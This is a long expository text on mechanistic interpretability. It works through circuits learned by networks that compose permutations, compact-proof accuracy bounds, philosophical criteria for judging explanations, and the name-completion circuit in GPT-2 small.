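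l(x) = b·ρ(x)a
r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′
u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′

Here b and b′ are members of B, a is another fixed vector, and the dot stands for the dot product, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up the neurons gives the circuit:

score(z) = −Σ b·ρ(z)b′ · max(0, b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′), summed over every b and b′ in B

Wu and colleagues prove that a list has the form they describe exactly when it uses a single representation and is constant on cosets, so their description of each list on its own adds little new. They do add an account of how the lists relate to one another. Within a neuron, the left list shares its b with the output weights, and the right list shares its b′ with them. All the neurons in a circuit have the same vector a. Together they cover every pair (b, b′), with equal total weight on each pair.

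These relations matter because of a step of algebra that depends on all of them. Since x and y only shuffle the members of B, one can relabel the members and rewrite the circuit as

score(z) = −Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · max(0, a·(b − b′))

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the permutation left over when z is compared with xy. This permutation leaves everything in place exactly when z is right. The 14,400 questions are therefore equivalent for the circuit, and if it gets one right, it gets them all right.

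The relations also explain a result that the first team had left open. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer low-dimensional representations, but the networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also has four dimensions. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest suitable set B has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of members, so the first needs 25 neurons and the second 100. Across the representations, the smaller this set was, the more often the networks had learned the representation.

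### Nine neurons worked by hand

The circuit for the triangle is small enough to work through on paper. Nobody needs to train this network, since the formula supplies its weights. The three arrows are

b₁ = (1, 0)  b₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)  b₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

and a = (0, 1), which points straight up and is perpendicular to b₁. The dot product of a with an arrow is then just the height of its corner: 0 for place 1, 0.87 for place 2 and −0.87 for place 3. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2.

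There are nine neurons, one for each choice of b and b′. For the neuron with b = bᵢ and b′ = bⱼ, the left number is the height of the place that x sends to i, and the right number is minus the height of the place that y sends j to. The two cancel exactly when those places are the same, which is when xy sends j to i, as the coset account describes. The neuron's output weight is −1 for answers that send j to i and +1/2 for all others.

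Now let x swap 1 and 2, and let y swap 2 and 3, so that the right answer is the turn 1→2→3→1. Three of the nine neurons are active, with activations of 0.87 for "1 stays at 1", 1.73 for "2 goes to 1" and 0.87 for "2 stays at 2". These add up to 3.46. Each candidate's score is half that sum, 1.73, minus 1.5 times the activation of every neuron whose move the candidate makes.

| Candidate answer | Moves that cost it | Score |
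|---|---|---|
| Turn 1→2→3→1 (right) | none | 1.73 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 1 stays at 1 | 0.43 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 2 stays at 2 | 0.43 |
| Do nothing | 1 stays at 1, 2 stays at 2 | −0.87 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 2 goes to 1 | −0.87 |
| Turn 1→3→2→1 | 2 goes to 1 | −0.87 |

The other 35 questions give the same six scores: 1.73 for the right answer, 0.43 for two wrong ones and −0.87 for three.

A person could check all 36 questions this way and understand no more than the student who memorised the XOR table. The rewritten formula shows why the right answer always scores highest. Each candidate's score is 1.73 minus one and a half times the total height gained by the corners that the leftover permutation lifts. For the right answer, that permutation moves nothing, so the score is 1.73. Any other permutation of three places at different heights must lift at least one corner, because the total height stays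 the same, so every wrong answer scores lower.

The heights must differ to rule out ties. If a pointed straight at corner 1, places 2 and 3 would be at the same height, so swapping them would not change the score, and a wrong answer would tie with the right one. Wu and colleagues prove that, for this kind of representation, the right answer has a maximal score whatever a is, though this allows for ties.

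If we reverse the sign of every output weight and change nothing else, the network gets all 36 questions wrong. The right answer scores −1.73, below all the others, and three wrong answers tie for first place at 0.87. Each neuron still uses a single irreducible representation and is still constant on cosets, so a report of only those two properties would be the same for this network and for the original, which gets every question right.

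Stander and colleagues also made a claim about the output weights. As Wu and colleagues restate it, each neuron's weights are lower for answers in its special coset (the ones that send j to i) than for answers outside it. This rules out the reversal, but it still allows other changes that break the network. Suppose we add a third of the trace of ρ(z) to every output weight, which is 2/3 for "do nothing", 0 for the swaps and −1/3 for the turns. In every neuron, the weights inside the special coset are now at most −1/3 and those outside are at least 1/6, so the claim still holds. Each neuron also still uses only its one representation. But the network now gets 24 of the 36 questions wrong. In the worked example, "do nothing" scores 1.44 and the right answer scores 0.58.

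Wu and colleagues list other gaps of this kind. Under the coset account, the left and right numbers should cancel in certain cases. Many choices of numbers would cancel in those cases, and some would also nearly cancel when they shouldn't. The account also omits the bias term, which is large in the trained networks.

As with the fridge, the findings left out how the parts relate, in this case how b, b′ and a recur from list to list and from neuron to neuron. Most of what the earlier teams reported was true, but when each team named an algorithm, it claimed to know more about how the network computes its answer than its findings about neurons showed.

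### Why the earlier tests had come out well

Both earlier teams had tested their explanations, and the triangle network helps show why the tests did not expose the gap. The trace algorithm predicts scores in the proportions 2 for the right answer, 0 for wrong answers that differ from it by a swap, and −1 for those that differ by a turn. The circuit's scores are different, but their correlation with the predicted ones is 0.89. If we keep only the part of the scores that the trace predicts, the right answer's score stays at 1.73 and the best wrong answer's score drops from 0.43 to 0, so the loss falls. Chughtai and colleagues had taken such a drop in loss as confirmation of their algorithm, but here it occurs in a network whose neurons each compare two heights.

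Stander and colleagues used interventions to test the coset account. They swapped the left and right input lists, reversed signs, added noise, and replaced max(0, t) with the absolute value |t|, each time using the account to predict the result. The predictions were correct. To see how much this proved, Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Since 53 is prime, the group for this clock has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

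| Change to the network | Accuracy, five objects (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy, 53-hour clock (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right lists | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left list | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace max(0, t) with \|t\| | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

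The clock networks had less training and start from a higher loss, so the effects differ in size, but each change moves the loss in the same direction in both kinds of network. The absolute-value result is the most informative, because Stander and colleagues had called it very strange and counted it against the trace algorithm, which does not predict it. Replacing max(0, t) with |t| lowered the loss in both kinds of network, and the new circuit explains why for permutations. max(0, t) equals half of t plus half of |t|, and the halves of t cancel when summed over all the pairs in B. Switching to |t| therefore doubles every score, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

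Wu and colleagues conclude that these interventions could have refuted the coset account, but gave it only weak support when they did not. The second team had itself warned that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data", and had used interventions for that reason. (How far experiments of this sort can go in general is a larger question.)

### A proof as a test

A stricter test is whether the explanation is good enough to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a network on every input establishes its accuracy, but takes no understanding. We can also guarantee that the accuracy is at least 0% without running the network at all. A *compact proof* lies between the two. It uses an explanation of the network's internals to guarantee some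 level of accuracy with less computation than running every input.

They studied a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and reports the largest. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. They found that the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. They trained 151 such networks and wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees.

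| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's paths and treat the order of the numbers as unimportant | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and they lost accuracy where that understanding was not quite faithful to it. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues think is the main obstacle to larger proofs. Small unexplained errors that look like noise may be harmless in practice, but if nobody knows how they combine across the network, the worst case soon becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful.

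Wu and colleagues turned each explanation of the permutation networks into a program that works as follows.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the *margin*, the amount by which the right answer beats the best wrong one in the idealised network. For the triangle this is 1.73 − 0.43 = 1.30. Under the new account the margin is the same for every question, so one question is enough.
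3. It computes a ceiling on the *distance* between the two networks for each question. This is the most by which the real network could score a wrong answer differently, plus any shortfall in its score for the right answer.
4. It counts the questions where the margin is larger than the distance. The real network must answer these correctly, and their share of all questions is the guaranteed accuracy, or *bound*.

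Suppose the real triangle network scores the right answer to some question 0.4 too low and a wrong one 0.3 too high. The two errors add up to 0.7, which is less than 1.30, so the right answer still scores higher.

A false explanation gives a poor guarantee because it produces an idealised network far from the real one. The guarantee is never higher than the true accuracy. The program takes less work than running every input because it avoids most of them, so its work grows with the square of the group's size rather than the cube. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge work in this field, values the method for assessing accuracy and simplicity together, both of which it counts among the virtues of an explanation.

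### What the test found on 100 networks

The coset account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% on all 100 networks. The new account's guarantee averaged 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds to compute, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others, a split that the average conceals. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found two departures from the formula. In some networks, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron. In others, the neurons did not cover all the pairs in B. Either departure breaks the algebra that makes all questions alike. The 55% of networks with neither problem had a mean guarantee of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other networks contributed practically nothing to the average.

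The time saving is only a second and a half, and it doesn't count the work of finding the explanation. For each network, the researchers also ran the most fragile step, which sorts the neurons' vectors into clusters, several times and kept the version with the best guarantee. The guarantees are still valid, because the program cannot overstate them, but the program only checks an explanation someone has already found. The result is interesting because the explanation captured enough of the network to replace most of the checking. But a program can carry out such a proof without anyone understanding it, so a good bound is evidence about the explanation and little evidence that the person offering it understands it.

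The 0% bound counts less against the coset account than it might seem. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and there is no formal rule for doing so. They assumed the worst wherever the account left something open, and they admit that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. In case the problem was that the account omits the bias term, they also trained networks without one, but the bound was still 0%. They consider a poor bound only weak evidence against an explanation, though a tight bound is strong evidence for one. The coset account does describe something real in the neurons, and a bound of zero doesn't reflect this.

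The 45 networks that did not fit are the clearest examples of true findings without an explanation. They learned the task, and all have both single-neuron properties that the earlier teams reported, but nobody has shown how their neurons combine. Wu and colleagues suggest that the networks with missing pairs may be approximating the full sum. They observe that those in which *a* varies tend to have higher loss and larger weights, as if training had settled on a poorer solution. They say they do not fully understand either kind. Results were no better for other groups of permutations, where 48% of networks trained on four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five did not fit. Attempts to guarantee the networks' loss, which reflects their confidence as well as their accuracy, gave no meaningful result.

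The researchers noticed these gaps because of the failed proofs. Judged by the earlier teams' measurements alone, all 100 networks would have looked equally well understood.

Later work has strengthened the findings about single neurons more than the account of how they combine. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained on group operations capture broader notions, such as which element leaves the others unchanged, whether order matters, and what the subgroups are. They found evidence that the networks' internal activity can capture such properties. This adds to what is known about what is in the networks, but leaves open how the networks use it.

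In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised form of training in which the network sees every question and each neuron squares its input instead of applying max(0, t). They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror-image partner, when the entries are complex numbers). They also derived one of the relations that Wu and colleagues had found by inspection. When a neuron's two input lists and its output weights are all written in terms of the representation, the output weights match the product of the input lists.

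This gives a mathematical reason for what Chughtai and colleagues saw in 2023. For groups in which order makes no difference, such as the hours on a clock under addition, He and colleagues also explain how the whole layer computes the answer. The neurons spread evenly over the available representations, their individual errors cancel, and the right answer wins by something like a majority vote. They have no such result yet for groups in which order matters, such as the permutations of five objects or even the six symmetries of a triangle.

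## What makes one explanation of a model better than another?

Reversing the sign of every output weight in the triangle network left both known properties of its neurons intact but made every answer wrong. The same neurons no longer worked together to combine permutations. Philosophers of science call parts that work together to produce something a *mechanism*, and several have applied the idea to neural networks.

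### What a mechanism is

Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, such as a fridge's compressor, and activities are what the parts do, such as squeezing vapour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition mostly offer descriptions like this one, meant to capture how scientists use the word "mechanism", rather than strict definitions.

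Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, traces how others developed the idea of mechanistic explanation. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen spoke of "explaining why by explaining how". To explain a phenomenon, scientists find the parts of the mechanism behind it, work out what each part does, and determine how they fit together. Carl Craver depicted mechanisms as nested levels, with the behaviour of the whole system at the top and its parts and their activities below. Each part can itself be a mechanism. The levels stop at components that people in a given line of work find unproblematic, so a repairer may stop at the compressor while an engineer goes on to its valves.

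Organisation belongs in the description because the same entities and activities can produce opposite results. If the compressor drove the hot vapour into the coil beside the food instead of the coil at the back, it would still squeeze vapour, and the refrigerant would still evaporate and condense. But the fridge would warm the food and cool the kitchen. You could not tell from a complete list of the parts and what they do whether the machine cools food or warms it.

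Rabiza finds the same ingredients in an image classifier. Its entities include neurons and the filters that slide across an image, and its activities include applying those filters and combining their results. The process starts when an image arrives and finishes with a probability for each label. But training, rather than a designer, determines much of how the parts work together, so researchers have to discover it.

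### Explaining a system as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that much research on explaining AI cannot discover this organisation. In the usual approach, which they call divide-and-conquer, researchers develop many separate methods, identify situations in which somebody needs an explanation, and match a method to each. For example, LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour to show which features of an input mattered most. Counterfactual explanations show people what change to the input would have changed a decision about them.

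Kästner and Crook accept that such methods help in particular cases. But they don't show how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or how the network will behave in untested situations. Using more methods doesn't solve the problem, because their findings often remain unconnected.

One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential part of a picture would correctly highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the written word over the fruit. Researchers looked inside CLIP and found neurons that respond to both images and text. Someone who knew about these neurons could explain the mistake and expect others like it.

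Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to study large networks the way biologists study organisms, through three connected activities. *Decomposition* breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, *localisation* assigns each function to a part of the system, and *recomposition* rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves.

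Olah's team generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They found that edge detectors feed into detectors for short lines, which combine with detectors for rough curves to form the curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were responding to particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial images and found that fill and colour made no difference. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is a small version of what Lillicrap and Kording asked for, a description good enough for someone to build a recogniser without training it.

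The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but it is only one circuit in the first five layers of one network. It is better evidence that researchers can find organisation inside a network than that they can explain a whole one. Kästner and Crook respond to the worry about size by saying that patterns recur and that researchers can gain important benefits without explaining every parameter. That is plausible, but it is in tension with their aim of capturing a trained model's entire functional structure.

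Their strategy also doesn't settle which of two mechanistic explanations to prefer. The first two teams that studied the permutation networks both broke them into parts, assigned functions to the parts and ran tests, but they proposed different algorithms.

### What an explanation must do to qualify

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start with four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. They call an explanation that meets all four *valid*.

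| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network itself, apart from the software around it | The chatbot got the date right because it searched the web |
| Ontic | The things it mentions are real, as far as we know | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It goes step by step from cause to effect, without gaps | The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms |
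| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out false | The seasons change when Zeus feels like it |

The last three examples are theirs, though they adapted the one about Zeus from the physicist David Deutsch. The causal-mechanistic condition also excludes correlations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks, and explanations that only state a purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood.

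The model-level condition excludes explanations that rely on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before it answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still see some value in such explanations. They acknowledge that people deal with whole AI systems, which may include tools and several models, and that explaining one network may not explain what the whole system does.

The ontic condition is hard to check because nobody can tell whether a feature is real just by looking at a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding in saying that a pattern of activity represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and inserting the pattern can make the network process an input as if it had the property when it does not.

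An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be useless. For example, the full record of a network's arithmetic on one input concerns the network, mentions only values that actually occur inside it, leaves no gaps, and makes a definite prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the *straightforward explanation* and note that it is also a formal proof that the network gives that output. Every network has one for every input, and it is as unhelpful as the table of XOR activations.

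#### Matching the steps as well as the answer

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* over some range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's.

The two XOR networks show the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Both return 0 on the input (1, 1), but the counting network's hidden neurons have the values 2 and 1, while the comparing network's are both 0. The comparing network is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the counting network because their outputs match on all four inputs. It is not explanatorily faithful, because their hidden values differ.

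This definition depends on the idea that a network that performs well on new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an idealised version of this the *ur-explanation*, and a researcher's explanation is supposed to match it. They support the idea with an argument from the philosophy of science, that our best theories' success at predicting new things would be a miracle if those theories were far from the truth. They argue that, similarly, a network could hardly succeed so well on new data if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. And it would be a strange coincidence if a researcher's explanation kept predicting the activity at each layer, including under interventions, without approximately matching the ur-explanation.

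The second step is stronger when the predictions are more demanding. The coset account of the permutation networks passed intervention tests that a false account could also have passed. Predicting the activity at every layer is a harder test, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion. We also can't use explanatory faithfulness to show what is wrong with the straightforward explanation, because that explanation matches every step perfectly.

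### Measuring connection

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of *explanatory virtues* for comparing valid explanations in their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. They take the virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give a formula for most of them.

The formulas that matter most for understanding concern how well an explanation fits several observations at once. Let x₁ to xₙ be the observations and E the explanation, and let P(x | E) be the probability of x if E is true. Then

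accuracy = P(x₁, …, xₙ | E)

descriptiveness = log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)

co-explanation = log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − descriptiveness

Accuracy is the probability of all the observations together under an explanation. Descriptiveness is based on the probability of each observation alone. Co-explanation is the remaining part of accuracy, which reflects how much the explanation makes the observations likely to occur together.

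The broken fridge's light is off and its compartment is warm. A loose plug that cuts the power half the time could explain both. So could two independent faults, one in the bulb and one in the cooling, each present half the time. This example ignores the time a compartment takes to warm up.

| Light | Compartment | Probability with a loose plug | Probability with separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
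| Off | Warm | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Off | Cold | 0 | 0.25 |
| On | Warm | 0 | 0.25 |
| On | Cold | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both explanations give "light off" a probability of 0.5, and both give "compartment warm" a probability of 0.5. They are equally descriptive. But the loose plug gives the pair a probability of 0.5, and the separate faults give it 0.25. The co-explanation scores are

loose plug: log(0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5)) = log 2

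separate faults: log(0.25 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5)) = log 1 = 0

Only the loose plug earns a bonus for tying the observations together. We can see why this measures connection by rewriting the fraction for two observations:

P(x₁, x₂ | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E)) = P(x₂ | x₁, E) ÷ P(x₂ | E)

The right-hand side is the factor by which learning the first observation multiplies the probability of the second. If the plug is loose, seeing the light off raises the probability of a warm compartment from 0.5 to 1, so the factor is 2. If the faults are separate, seeing the light off doesn't change the probability of a warm compartment, so the factor is 1.

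*Unification* is the average co-explanation over the results we would expect if the explanation were true. For the loose plug it is also log 2, because both possible results have a co-explanation of log 2. But a unified explanation is riskier. If the light were off and the milk still cold, the loose plug would have an accuracy of zero, while the separate faults would still have 0.25.

This is a precise version of part of what philosophers mean when they say that understanding consists in seeing connections. The formula deals only with connections between observations, whatever accounts for them. Someone who claims only that the light and the cooling always fail together, with no idea why, assigns the same probabilities as someone who suspects the plug, so both get the same score. The causal-mechanistic condition is needed to separate the two. The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone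 grasps the connection.

### The other virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* separates three kinds of *simplicity*. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down given what we already know, and complexity can be the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Conspiracy theories often score well on descriptiveness and co-explanation because they tie many odd facts to one hidden cause, but they usually lack simplicity because they need elaborate additions to explain why nobody has exposed the plot.

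An explanation's *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to observations made after it was devised. The standard example is Einstein's prediction of how far the sun would bend starlight, which Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse observations supported. Interpretability researchers often test a practical kind of fruitfulness, for example by checking whether the features they have found help them remove knowledge from a model.

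An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes make it worse. The formula subtracts a measure of complexity k from the fit with the data:

hv(E) = log accuracy − k(E)

An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter is sad while her daughter Persephone is with Hades. We could replace Demeter with another goddess and predict the same seasons, so the score would stay the same. The tilt of the earth's axis is much harder to replace. It explains why one hemisphere gets more direct sunlight than the other and implies that, contrary to the myth, Australia has winter during the European summer.

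An explanation has *lawfulness* if it appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks. Lawfulness has no formula. "All gases expand when heated at constant pressure" is a law, whereas every member of a certain school board being bald could only be a coincidence. Laws alone do not make an explanation mechanistic, since "metals expand when heated" doesn't say how a rod gets longer. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation can be both lawful and mechanistic, because a step-by-step explanation can cite laws. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they compare researchers who only catalogue features to a biologist who names every beetle without learning how the species evolved or interact.

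The framework treats simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations, but does not assign them weights. If one explanation is simpler and another more accurate, researchers may choose according to what they need the explanation for.

### How current methods score

*Evaluating Explanations* grades four methods on whether they take each virtue into account well, moderately or poorly. On two of the criteria, the grades are:

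| Method | Causal mechanism | General laws |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poorly | Poorly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderately | Poorly |
| Circuit analysis | Well | Poorly |
| Compact proofs | Well | Moderately |

*Clustering* sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses one typical member of each group as a guide to how the network handles the rest. Researchers can test this kind of explanation and simplify it by using fewer groups. But it doesn't show how the network produces its output, and unusual inputs can make it misleading.

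Sparse autoencoders do better on accuracy and simplicity. They also provide some co-explanation, because they describe all the activity at a layer with the same list of patterns. But they can be easy to vary. Some patterns can be changed with little effect on the network's output, and researchers often lengthen the list without a clear reason.

The usual measure of simplicity makes this worse because it counts how many patterns are active at a time. Even a list with a separate pattern for every input would need only one active pattern each time. Conciseness penalises long lists, because picking one pattern from about a thousand takes 10 bits and picking one from about a million takes 20. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, training sparse autoencoders for conciseness avoids splitting features needlessly and gives researchers a principled way to choose the length of the list.

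Circuit analysis scores well on accuracy and falsifiability, because researchers check whether changes to the circuit and to the network have matching effects. It scores poorly on unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. Researchers usually explain one task at a time, and they aren't rewarded if two circuits share parts. There are hints that networks reuse parts. For example, researchers have found that pairs of attention heads that pick up patterns from earlier in a prompt are involved in many tasks.

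Compact proofs come out best, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity and because, in general, only a causal explanation gives a useful guarantee.

This ranking is not fully independent, because Jaburi was one of the researchers who used compact proofs on the permutation networks. The comparison is also uneven, since the other three methods produce explanations and a compact proof only checks them. The grades reflect what each method encourages researchers to value, so a particular circuit explanation can be poor even though circuit analysis has a good grade for accuracy.

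### Problems with the framework

#### Few explanations come with probabilities

Most of the formulas require explanations that assign probabilities, and explanations of networks rarely do. For example, "This neuron detects curves" gives no probability that the neuron will respond to a faint curve in a corner. If we read the claim strictly, a single exception gives it an accuracy of zero. If we allow for errors, the score depends on how many we allow: the penalty for a wrong prediction is about 6.6 bits if we assume that the explanation fails 1% of the time, but only 3.3 bits if we assume 10%. *Evaluating Explanations* grades the four methods with a verbal rubric instead of the formulas. Compact proofs avoid the problem by replacing the probability with a guaranteed accuracy.

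Co-explanation also fails to distinguish between explanations that predict everything correctly and with certainty. The one-sentence account of how the XOR network works and a table that lists its four outputs both give each output a probability of 1, and all four together a probability of 1. Both therefore have a co-explanation of log 1, which is zero, even though the one-sentence account supplies the connection that the student with the memorised table was missing.

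One repair is to score the general idea before filling in the details. Suppose someone knows that the network returns one value when the inputs match and the other value when they differ, but does not know which is which. Each output then has a probability of 0.5, and all four together also have a probability of 0.5, because one output determines the other three. The fraction is 0.5 ÷ 0.5⁴ = 8, so the co-explanation is log 8. Treating the four outputs as unrelated coin flips gives a joint probability of 0.5⁴, so the fraction is 1 and the co-explanation is zero. The repaired measure gives the right explanation a higher score, but the score now depends on which details researchers choose to leave open.

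#### Simplicity depends on the language

The length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary available. A mathematician who knows the term "representation" can describe the permutation circuit in a few lines, while someone who doesn't needs several pages. Counting the things an explanation mentions is no more reliable, since a whole attention head and a single weight might each count as one.

An explanation's length depends on the language it is written in, a problem partly addressed by writing both explanations in the same language before comparing them. Changing the programming language also provably alters the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the program does. But that amount can be larger than the difference between two short explanations, and no general procedure can find the shortest program. Compact proofs use a more concrete measure, the amount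 of computation, although something easy for a computer to check may still be hard for a person to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a compressed zip file need not give anyone more understanding than the original.

*Evaluating Explanations* lists how to measure simplicity as an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its audience already has. This dependence is reasonable if we value simplicity because it makes an explanation easier to grasp. It fits less well with treating simplicity as a sign of truth, because learning group theory can change which explanation a reader finds simplest, but it doesn't change the network's mechanism.

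#### Do the virtues point to truth?

Philosophers disagree about whether such virtues are reasons to believe an explanation or only reasons to find it convenient. *Evaluating Explanations* sides with the first view and relies largely on the philosopher Samuel Schindler's defence of it. The answer may differ from one virtue to another, as the standard rule for updating probabilities suggests:

log P(E | x) = log P(E) + descriptiveness + co-explanation − log P(x)

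The left-hand side is the log of the explanation's probability after the observations, and log P(E) is the log of its probability before them. The last term is the same for every rival explanation. Descriptiveness and co-explanation therefore raise the probability that an explanation is true, as long as it assigns probabilities to the observations. Unification doesn't appear in the equation. We can calculate it without observing anything, and the loose-plug explanation is equally unified whether or not the plug is loose. A unified explanation makes a riskier prediction, which counts in its favour if the prediction comes true.

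Simplicity counts only through log P(E), so it supports an explanation only if we already have reason to think that simpler explanations are more likely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think so for neural networks. A network that succeeds on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and a shorter description can capture those regularities. But they accept that networks may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Lillicrap and Kording expected a competent network to store many facts that can't be derived from a shorter principle. Where networks do this, a preference for simple explanations would mislead researchers about those parts of the network. Even many of the small permutation networks didn't fit the simple formula that described the others.

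Fruitfulness is arguably a better sign of truth than simplicity, because an explanation may fit old data only because somebody adjusted it to fit, which is impossible with observations that do not exist yet. Interpretability researchers can produce new observations whenever they like by changing something inside the network and running it again.

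## Can experiments on a network show that an explanation is right?

An explanation of what part of a network does also implies what should happen if that part did something else. For example, one explanation of the counting network for XOR is that h₂ signals when both inputs are on, and then subtracts two from the output. If that is right, patching h₂ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should lower the output by exactly two. It does, and any other result would have shown that the explanation was wrong.

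Researchers can control experiments on a network more tightly than experiments in most sciences. They can run the network twice on the same input, change one number inside it the second time, and know that nothing else differed at the start. However, an explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong. The coset account of the permutation networks correctly predicted the effects of several interventions, but those interventions had similar effects on clock networks, where the account could not be true.

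### A circuit for finishing a sentence

For several years, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the template for this kind of research. It examined how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, correctly completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary".

They made test sentences from 15 templates with random names. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names before the model converted them into probabilities. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

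A person could do the task by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and giving the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads do essentially this.

| Heads | Number | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
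| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they used *path patching*, which replaces what one head sends along chosen routes with what it would have sent for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between the two scores shrinks a lot, those routes matter.

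They then tested what each kind of head does. For example, they calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Another experiment tested whether the early heads pass on *which* name occurs twice or *where* it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in the early heads' output from sentences with a different position signal, and the gap shrank at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. The two roles would produce different results, so this was a better test than showing only that the heads matter.

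### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They did not set the outputs to zero because that can disrupt later parts of the network that depend on their usual level. Using the average removes information about particular names but keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar.

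*Faithfulness* in this study is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. The circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, with an average gap 0.46 smaller than the model's.

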